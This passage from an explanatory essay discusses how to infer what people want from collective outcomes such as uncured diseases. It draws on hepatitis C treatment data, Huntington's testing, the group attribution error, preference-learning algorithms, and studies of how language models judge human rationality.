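| People do not much want cures | 20% | 31% |

Further uncured diseases barely change her belief, because the two remaining explanations predict them equally well. A country whose institutions ignore everyone produces exactly as many cures as one whose people do not care. She started out thinking the first explanation twice as likely as the second, and further diseases do not change that ratio, so no number of them can take her belief below 67%.

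That floor depends on the 50% chance she assigned to institutions ignoring everyone. If she had assigned 10%, enough uncured diseases could have lowered her estimate to 29%. She would do better to study how the institutions work than to keep adding diseases.

Evidence with a shared cause is weaker than it looks. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on this number tend to be "remarkably low". In the example, the fifty diseases count as about 28 independent ones, and no number of diseases would count as more than 34.

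It is easy to find real diseases that remain uncured for shared reasons. A list of twenty neglected tropical diseases, for example, mainly gives an observer repeated evidence that drugs for poor patients earn little. Alzheimer's and HIV raise different scientific problems, but American research on both depends heavily on the budget of the National Institutes of Health.

### A procedure for discounting

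The model suggests five steps for anyone who wants to infer preferences from an outcome:

1. List the links between people wanting something and getting it.
2. For each link, estimate how much more likely it is to hold if people want the thing than if they do not.
3. Look for causes that several outcomes share, and count those outcomes as fewer pieces of evidence.
4. Give more weight to decisive choices, such as taking a safer job for lower pay, than to outcomes that nobody chose, with ballot measures somewhere in between.
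5. Compare places or times where institutions differ and preferences probably do not.

Hepatitis C is a good test of these steps because it has a cure that many patients do not get. Thompson, Symum and colleagues (2022), in *Vital Signs*, followed 47,687 insured American adults who tested positive in 2019 or 2020. Within 360 days, only 35% of patients with private insurance, 28% of those on Medicare and 23% of those on Medicaid, the public insurance for poor Americans, had started taking the pills that cure the disease. An observer might conclude that most of these patients did not much mind having hepatitis C.

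Before a patient starts treatment, her doctor has to prescribe the pills, her insurer has to approve them, she has to afford her share of the cost, and she has to collect them. Thompson and colleagues could not tell from insurance records which of these four conditions had not been met. If each were met 75% of the time, independently of the others, only 32% of patients would start treatment even if they all wanted it.

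Besides limiting treatment to people with badly damaged livers, some states required Medicaid patients to go a set time without alcohol or drugs first. One rule may have stopped many patients, so a thousand untreated patients in such a state are weaker evidence of what individuals want than a thousand who each had a free choice.

The last step is possible because many states relaxed these rules at different times between 2015 and 2019. Davey, Costello and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in Use of Hepatitis C Direct-Acting Antivirals*, studied 39 state programmes, 32 of which relaxed or dropped at least one rule. They compared the change in treatment in each of these 32 states with the change over the same months in states that had not yet relaxed their rules. Treatment rose everywhere, but it rose by an extra 966 courses per 100,000 people on Medicaid each quarter in the states that relaxed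 their rules.

Patients in these states are unlikely to have started wanting treatment in the same quarter that the rules changed. Some states acted only after patients sued them, so patients there may have wanted treatment more to begin with. But Davey and colleagues found no difference in treatment between the two groups of states before the change, and the rise afterwards was sudden and lasted at least five quarters. This is good evidence that the rules had been keeping the pills from people who wanted them.

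It is less clear which rules mattered. Davey and colleagues found that treatment rose when states relaxed rules about liver damage or about which doctors could prescribe, but not when they relaxed rules about sobriety. *Medicaid Expansion and Restriction Policies for Hepatitis C Treatment* (Furukawa, Ingber and colleagues, 2024) did find lower treatment rates in states with sobriety rules. But those states may differ from the others in other ways, so Davey and colleagues' before-and-after comparison is somewhat more convincing.

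A comparison between countries involves a much larger difference in institutions. Egypt's national hepatitis committee got sofosbuvir for $900 a course, about a hundredth of the American price, according to a committee member in the interview *Gamal Shiha*. Egypt then offered free screening and treatment. According to *Egypt's Ambitious Strategy to Eliminate Hepatitis C Virus*, its campaign screened nearly 50 million of the 62 million people it aimed to reach, at sites open twelve hours a day, seven days a week. *Hepatitis C Elimination in Egypt* reports that more than 4 million Egyptians have had treatment based on sofosbuvir, and that the share of the population with hepatitis C fell from 6% in 2015 to less than 0.5% in 2021.

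Egypt shows that people will take the pills in huge numbers when they are free and easy to get. But it is a worse comparison than the one between American states, because Egyptians may also have wanted treatment more. With 6% of the population infected, many Egyptians must have known somebody with the disease, and the president backed a media campaign that urged people to get tested.

Restrictive rules do not fully explain why so many patients in the United States go untreated. Medicaid's rules do not apply to private insurance, yet most privately insured patients had not started treatment within a year. *Comparison of Care Cascade Outcome Measures for Hepatitis C* (Symum, Hoots and colleagues, 2026), which used later data from the same insurance database, found that 48.6% of commercially insured patients started treatment, compared with 33.6% of those on Medicaid. About a fifth of the untreated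 patients later tested negative, so some had recovered on their own or got the pills in a way the database missed, but many had done neither.

Some untreated patients may not have wanted treatment much. Among privately insured patients in the study by Thompson and colleagues, 23% of those aged 18 to 29 started treatment, compared with 42% of those in their fifties. Hepatitis C usually takes decades to destroy a liver, so a 25-year-old who feels well may be in no hurry. But she may also have more trouble finding a doctor or paying her share of the bill. An observer should therefore become only slightly more confident that young patients care less about treatment, and should check how many start it where the pills are free before concluding more.

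### An outcome that should count heavily

Sometimes the naive observer's numbers are about right. Huntington's disease is a fatal inherited brain disease that usually begins in middle age. The child of a parent who has it has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation that causes it, and a genetic test can detect the mutation years before symptoms appear.

Before the test existed, researchers asked people at risk whether they would take it. According to *Protocol for stage 2 of the GaP study*, far more said yes than took the test once it became available. Nobody who had said no went on to take it. Only a minority of people at risk have ever had the test.

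Suppose an observer who had seen those early surveys was 80% confident that most people at risk wanted to know whether they would get the disease. The test works, so a failure of the science cannot explain low uptake. Each person's choice is decisive, because anyone who takes the test gets their own result, and nobody can free ride on someone else's. The chance that only a minority would take the test might be 0.1 if most people at risk wanted to know, and 0.9 if most did not. These figures are again illustrative, but this time they are reasonable, and on learning that only a minority took the test, the observer should lower her confidence from 80% to 31%.

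The share of people who take the test is a collective outcome, since nobody chose it. It is strong evidence of what individuals want because it is a count of individual choices, with no budget committee or patent law between those choices and the result.

People's reasons for refusing the test also suggest that many do not want to know. In a survey of Slovak families, *Psychosocial Impact of Huntington's Disease and Incentives to Improve Care*, people at risk said they were afraid of stigma and of learning something they could never unlearn. The fear of stigma is partly a fear of how other people would treat them, so some might take the test in a kinder society, but the fear of knowing would remain.

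When people refuse the genetic test for Huntington's, their refusal is no evidence that they don't want a cure, because the test does not offer one. The GaP protocol notes that an effective preventive treatment can make people more willing to have a genetic test. Someone who refuses the Huntington's test today might take it if a drug could prevent the disease.

### Discounting too much

An observer can also discount outcomes too heavily. Suppose she decides that institutions ignore preferences completely, so research has the same 0.1 chance of being funded regardless of what people want. The likelihood ratio is then 0.99/0.99, or 1, and her estimate stays at 80% no matter how many diseases remain uncured. It would also have to stay at 80% after a cure, because she thinks a cure is equally likely whether or not people want one.

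Under probability theory, if a cure would strengthen an observer's belief that people wanted it, the lack of a cure must weaken that belief. She cannot credit people's wishes when a cure comes and blame only institutions when it does not. In the two-link model, a cure had a 2.6% chance of coming and would have raised the second observer's belief by 12.3 percentage points. The other 97.4% of the time, her belief falls by about 0.33 points. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall balance exactly. They have to, because if she expected her belief to rise on average, she would already have reason to raise it.

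Explaining away a result is not always a mistake, though. Gershman (2019), in *How to never be wrong*, argues that people can rationally keep a belief despite contrary evidence if they can blame another assumption. Gershman uses the discovery of Neptune as an example. Uranus had strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, and astronomers blamed an unseen planet instead of the theory. In 1846 they looked where the planet should be and found it. Astronomers later blamed another unseen planet, named Vulcan, for oddities in Mercury's orbit, but they never found it because this time Newton's theory was wrong.

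Someone who blames institutions should likewise look for something she can check. If Medicaid's rules were keeping patients from treatment, treatment should have risen when states relaxed them, and on average it did. But Davey and colleagues found no significant rise in states where private companies ran most of the Medicaid coverage for these drugs. The estimate for those states was too uncertain to rule out either no rise or one larger than the average. The companies may have kept stricter rules of their own, as some are known to have done, and she could check by reading them. If she instead blames the companies, then doctors, then stigma, without checking, she can never discover that some patients do not want the pills.

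In the worst cases, people treat the lack of evidence for their view as support for it. In February 1942, Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, told a congressional hearing that Japanese Americans had committed no sabotage so far, and that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He took it to mean they were waiting for the right moment. Sabotage would also have counted as evidence of disloyalty, so nothing Japanese Americans did could have counted in their favour. The government later imprisoned about 120,000 of them.

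An observer who explains away every outcome keeps the belief she started with, which may be little more than her own opinion. An official who cares about dementia research can claim that the public wants it and blame every small budget on politics. A colleague can defend space travel in the same way, and no budget could prove either of them wrong. Each should be able to name a result that would change his mind. For the first official, it might be a vote in which people who knew what the research would cost them chose a tax refund instead.

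## How people and machines draw this inference

Very few people multiply likelihood ratios before judging a society by its condition. Psychologists have tested how people make such judgements, and computer scientists have written programs that infer what someone wants from the state of a room.

### The group attribution error

Scott Allison and David Messick described the group attribution error in 1985. In one of their experiments, participants read that a country's leader had decided either to open diplomatic relations with another country, Berelone, or to break them off. They then guessed how a typical citizen of the leader's country felt about Berelone. They guessed that the citizen felt friendlier toward Berelone when the leader had decided to open relations.

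That need not be an error, since elected leaders try to please voters. But participants drew the strongest conclusions about Soviet citizens, who had less say over their leader than American or Dutch citizens. As Corneille, Yzerbyt and colleagues (2001) recount in *Threat and the Group Attribution Error*, Allison and Messick first suggested that participants expected Soviet citizens to agree with their leader, but a follow-up study did not support this. They then suggested that people see foreigners as more alike than their compatriots. That does not explain why the effect was weaker for the Dutch, who were also foreigners to the participants. Corneille and colleagues proposed that people jump to conclusions about groups that threaten them.

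To test this, they gave Belgian students a story in which local members of the National Front, a French far-right party, voted on whether to support spending a small town's surplus on night security patrols. Every student read that 57% of the members had voted in favour. Some read that the proposal needed 50% and had passed, and others that it needed 67% and had failed. The students then rated a typical member's attitude to the patrols from 1 (very unfavourable) to 9 (very favourable).

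Since all the students knew the exact vote, the threshold gave them no further information about what the members wanted. Yet they rated the typical member's attitude at 6.70 on average if the proposal had passed and 5.63 if it had failed. The effect depended on how much support the party had in the town, which Corneille and colleagues varied to make the group seem more or less threatening:

| Party's support in the town | Average rating if the proposal passed | Average rating if it failed |
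|---|---|---|
| 40% (more threatening) | 7.18 | 5.34 |
| 4% (less threatening) | 6.12 | 5.93 |

Each figure in the table is based on only 16 students. The difference of 0.19 points for the less threatening group has a margin of error of about one point either way, so students may have made the same mistake about that group too. The paper also reports removing 7 of 81 students for misremembering the story, which should leave 74, but it gives results for only 64.

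A second experiment, with 83 other students, produced a similar pattern. This time the alternative to the patrols was a propaganda campaign in a local secondary school, and students rated which of the two a typical member preferred. Those who read about the threatening group thought its members preferred the patrols if that proposal had passed and the propaganda if it had failed. These students knew that most members had voted for the patrols, but not how many supported the propaganda.

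Allison and others had found the basic error in several earlier experiments, but higher stakes did not always make it worse. In 1990 Allison, Leila Worth and Melissa King reported a strong effect when the decision did not affect participants personally and none when it did. Corneille and colleagues suggested, though they admitted they were speculating, that people think more carefully when they have something to gain or lose, and less carefully when a group offends their values.

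People also tend to avoid the error when they judge their own group, whose decisions they are more likely to attribute to its rules. An American may blame Congress for her country's small dementia budget but blame the Danish people for Denmark's.

An observer of an uncured disease has no equivalent of the exact vote count that Corneille's students had. Her reliance on the outcome is more excusable, because it may be most of what she knows. But the students relied on the outcome even though the vote count was much better evidence, so she will probably rely on it too much.

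### Reading one person's choices

People are much better at inferring one person's preferences when they can see the options. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that Alan Jern and others published in 2017. Participants saw 47 choices that somebody had made between sets of items, such as sweets, and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular item. For example, someone who gives up a blue and a green sweet to get a red one probably likes red more than someone who gives up only a blue one. The participants' rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a statistical model that assumed the chooser was roughly rational, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

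Outside a laboratory, an observer has to work out what the options were. In an example from *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), Alice and Bob share one burrito at a food truck, and what we infer depends on what else we think they could have done. If the truck had only one burrito left, they may both just have been hungry, but if it had plenty, they are probably close. An observer who thinks a country chose not to cure Alzheimer's is assuming an option that nobody had.

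### Inferring what Alice wants from the state of a room

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that infers preferences from a situation, without a record of the choices that led to it. In the main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. Alice has been moving around the room, and the vase is still intact. If she did not mind breaking it, she might well have walked through it by now, so the robot should infer that she wants it intact and go round it.

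The program, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, describes Alice's goals as weights on features of the room, such as the number of broken vases. For any set of weights, it calculates how she would probably behave, assuming that she usually chooses better actions over worse ones and does so more reliably when the difference is large. It then adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to the room as it is now:

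P(state | goals) = the sum of P(history | goals) over every history that ends in that state.

The program looks for weights that make this probability high, while a prior keeps it from choosing extreme ones.

To do this, the program needs information about what happens in the room when nobody interferes. In one test, a toy train ran round a track by itself. The program put no weight on where the train was, because the train would have moved whatever Alice wanted. It still inferred that she did not want the train broken.

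Another test had apple trees and a basket with two apples in it. Nobody gave the robot a task. The program inferred from the basket that Alice wanted apples, and the robot picked more. Under two other methods, designed to stop robots from making unwanted changes, the robot left the apples on the trees.

The apple test also shows how the inference can go wrong. The program has to assume how long Alice has been acting, and Shah and colleagues varied this assumption. If the program assumes she had 100 steps, it concludes that she does not care much about apples, because she collected only two and could have collected many more.

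Suppose, using invented numbers, that Alice takes each chance to pick an apple with probability 0.9 if she wants apples and 0.1 if she does not. She had two chances and took both. The probability of this is 0.81 if she wants apples and 0.01 if she does not, so the basket is strong evidence that she wants them. Now suppose that the program wrongly assumes she had 20 chances:

if she wants apples: 190 × 0.9² × 0.1¹⁸ ≈ 0.00000000000000015

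if she does not: 190 × 0.1² × 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.29.

The 190 is the number of ways to choose two chances out of 20. The basket holds the same two apples, but the program is now almost certain that Alice does not want apples. Someone makes the same mistake by counting every year without a cure as a year in which people could have had one.

Overestimating the time did not cause this problem with the vase. The longer the vase has stood unbroken while Alice walked around, the stronger the evidence that she cares about it. What people maintain may therefore be better evidence of what they want than what they have not yet achieved. A city that has kept its tap water clean for a century has probably worked to do so, but a city without a cure for Alzheimer's may still have tried to find one.

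The program failed when the vase stood far from Alice's route. She had no reason to go near it, so its survival was no evidence of what she wanted. The program gave broken vases a weight close to zero, just as it would have if the evidence had shown that she was indifferent to them, and the robot walked through the vase. The robot avoided the vase once the program allowed for the possibility that Alice had started somewhere else, because she might then have had to walk around it.

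Shah and colleagues call their assumptions unrealistic. The rooms were small grids, the program was given an exact model of how they worked, and the researchers chose the features by hand. They also point out that the program would not infer that people want oxygen in the air, because people did not put it there. In 2021 David Lindner, Shah and others extended the method to simulated robots with moving limbs. The new program learned the features and how the simulated world worked, and could reproduce a skill from a single snapshot of a robot performing it, though the snapshot still came from one robot pursuing one goal.

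### From one Alice to a million people

A program that models a whole society as a single person, Alice, could account for the difficulty of science. If its model included the fact that most experiments fail, it would predict that many diseases would remain uncured even if Alice dreaded them. But it could not account for free riding, which requires more than one person.

In the earlier example, a million people each value a cure at $100, and finding it would cost $20 million. If the program treats them as one person, it will infer from the missing cure that the cure is worth less than $20 million to that person, or an average of less than $20 to each of the million. Shah and colleagues suggest that later programs could model an environment as the work of several people with different goals. To allow for free riding, such a program would also have to model how those people respond to one another.

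Inverse game theory does this. It starts from what each person did and looks for payoffs under which nobody would have gained by acting differently, given what everyone else did. Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to people who act over many steps, as Alice does. In the example, a self-interested person gains from giving only if she values the cure at more than $20 million, so if nobody gives, the program can infer only that nobody values it that highly. Its conclusion depends almost entirely on what it assumes about how people could have paid for the cure:

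| Assumption about the million people | What the lack of a cure implies |
|---|---|
| They act as one person | Its average value is at most $20 each |
| They voted on a $20 tax to fund the cure, and a majority was enough | At least half of them value it at $20 or less |
| They are self-interested and could only give voluntarily | Nobody values it at more than $20 million |

Only the last row is consistent with everyone valuing the cure at $100. Somebody has to give the program the right rules, because they are hard to work out from behaviour. In 2015 Volodymyr Kuleshov and Okke Schrijvers showed that, for many kinds of game, a computer can efficiently find payoffs that fit people's behaviour if it knows the game's structure. No known method can efficiently find both the payoffs and the structure in general.

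Even with the right rules, the program cannot determine whether each person values the cure at $1 or $100, because both answers fit the data equally well. Computer scientists call this a failure of identifiability, and more data of the same kind would not fix it. The observer would have to see people act under different rules. For example, if a donor promised to add money to every gift, people who valued the cure at $100 would start to give when the donor added about $200,000 to each dollar. A vote on the $20 tax would be much more practical. Economists can infer two spouses' preferences from their shared purchases by assuming that the couple chooses efficiently, but that assumption fails for people who leave a worthwhile cure unfunded.

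Assuming that people are purely self-interested can also lead to absurd conclusions. If a woman gives $20 to the search for this cure, the program will infer that she values her own cure at $20 million or more, when she probably just cares about other people. A program that allowed for altruism could explain her gift more sensibly, but it would have to estimate another unknown quantity.

### Separating goals from mistakes

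Another test by Shah and colleagues involved a toy train that ran on batteries. One battery was missing and the train was running. The program could hardly distinguish a wish to keep the train running from a dislike of batteries, since either would lead Alice to put a battery in the train. Inferring her goals is harder still if she may also be bad at pursuing them.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) separates a person into a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the behaviour, then p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and has to infer p and R from it.

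The workers who cut artificial stone without a respirator show why this inference is difficult. One who leaves his off every day may want comfort and be good at getting it, or he may want healthy lungs and be bad at protecting them. He may also have no preferences and act purely from habit, or even want to wear the respirator and always do the opposite of what he wants. The last two explanations are implausible, but each predicts what he does. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any reward function and any behaviour, there is some planner, meaning a way of turning preferences into actions, that would produce that behaviour. Watching him in more workshops would not solve the problem, because the proof applies even if the observer knows what he would do in every situation.

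Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by picking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argued that picking the simplest explanation does not help in working out what people want. A sensible account of human behaviour needs a lot of detail about people's biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A program that assumes people want whatever they do is much shorter. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes very little extra code, so simplicity cannot show whether the stone cutter wants healthy lungs or diseased ones.

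People nevertheless manage to judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. For instance, most people assume that a stone cutter does not want lung disease. Armstrong and Mindermann consider revealed preference an approximation that is often acceptable but that people can take too far, because someone who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail.

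This proof does not make learning from behaviour hopeless, since a few good assumptions may rule out the silly explanations. For example, Owain Evans and colleagues wrote programs that infer what a person wants while also looking for particular biases, such as short-sightedness.

Many other methods assume that mistakes are random, and they can go badly wrong when somebody keeps making the same mistake. Suppose a program assumes that a man who values his lungs leaves his respirator off on 10% of days, that a man who doesn't value them leaves it off on 90% of days, and that the days are independent. After ten days without it, the likelihood ratio against his valuing his lungs is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one. But if one habit explains all ten days, they are not much stronger evidence than one day. Similarly, fifty uncured diseases are weaker evidence of what people want if the same institutions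 neglect them all.

In a society, institutions play part of the planner's role, because they turn what people want into what they get. An uncured disease is consistent with almost any set of wants if the observer can assume any institutions she likes. But institutions are much easier to inspect than the planner in somebody's head. Anyone can look up Medicaid's rules on hepatitis C drugs and see what happened when states relaxed them. Even then, the observer has to assume that most patients who took the pills wanted to be cured. Few people would dispute that, but Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that she cannot prove it from behaviour alone.

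### Language models as observers

People now also ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, questions about society. These models learned from human writing, so they may have picked up people's habits of inference.

Liu and colleagues asked five models from 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to predict which of two gambles a person would choose, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. They compared the predictions with people's real choices on 9,831 such problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the higher average payoff, while people's choices had a correlation of only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions of what monkeys would choose were closer to people's choices than its predictions for people were.

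They also gave the models the 47 choices from Jern's experiment. GPT-4o's rankings correlated with people's at 0.97 when the items were sweets and 0.87 when they were electric shocks. So GPT-4o inferred preferences from choices much as people do, including by assuming that others are more rational than they are.

Newer models seem to share this assumption. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had models play a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two-thirds, someone who expects the others to average 50 should pick 33, and someone who expects them to pick 33 should pick 22. Perfectly strategic players who expect the same of each other all pick 0. The models played closer to this solution than people do. They included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according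 to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*.

Other recent studies have tested how models make choices themselves or imitate people's choices, with mixed results. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), models that took the place of participants in business experiments came closer to the best possible decisions than people had. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models trained to reason before answering tend to maximise their average winnings unless instructed otherwise. But Bini and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, though often more rational answers to questions about beliefs.

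Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested twelve models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on choices between a cheaper product and a better one. Describing a purchase as a treat makes people choose the better product more often, because they care more about quality and less about price. The models also chose the better product more often, but the ten whose sensitivity to price and quality the researchers could measure showed both changes in only 26% of the cases tested. So when a model makes the same choice as a person, it may not have weighed the options the same way, and an observer who uses it to simulate people could easily misjudge why they chose as they did.

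A model that assumes people are rational may still judge an uncured disease correctly. If it applied the assumption to each individual, it would expect free riding and infer little from the missing cure. It would make the naive observer's mistake only if it treated the whole country as one rational person. None of these experiments shows which a model would do.

Tests of how models explain success and failure are a little closer to the question. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) found that larger models tended to explain how individuals fared by effort or ability, while smaller ones relied more on luck or task difficulty. If a large model explained a country's failures this way, it might attribute an uncured disease to a lack of effort. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) also tested how models explain behaviour, but only that of individuals. *Investigating the Impact of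 LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) includes a test called "group attribution", but it measures whether a person's gender biases a model's judgements.

Models may be able to help people work out what the options were, which is often difficult. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* proposes using them to generate the alternatives that Alice and Bob might have considered before they shared a burrito. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combines a language model with the kind of statistical reasoning that Jern's experiment tested. Its program tracks somebody walking towards a restaurant and infers what food she likes, taking into account which restaurants are open. A similar program could be given the information that a cure was never available, though it would need a much longer list of options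 for a country than for one person choosing a restaurant.

The closest test of inference from collective outcomes runs in the opposite direction, from what members want to what the group should do. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) tested three models on choosing for groups whose members disagreed, in cases where two aggregation rules would pick different winners. When the instructions specified a rule, the models applied it correctly in all 1,500 trials. When the instructions specified no rule, the models' choices often differed. In one experiment, the share of choices that matched one of the rules ranged from 27% to 61%, depending on the model. The ability to follow a specified rule does not show that the models would take into account the rule that produced an outcome when inferring what the members wanted.

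A short search found no study of whether language models correctly infer individuals' preferences from a collective outcome. Researchers could easily adapt the Belgian experiment by telling a model that 57% of a group supported a proposal, varying the threshold for passing it, and checking whether the model's rating of the typical member changed. They could also describe a country with an uncured disease and vary only how it had tried to fund research. The model should infer less demand for a cure if voters had rejected a $20 tax to fund it than if an appeal for $20 gifts had failed.
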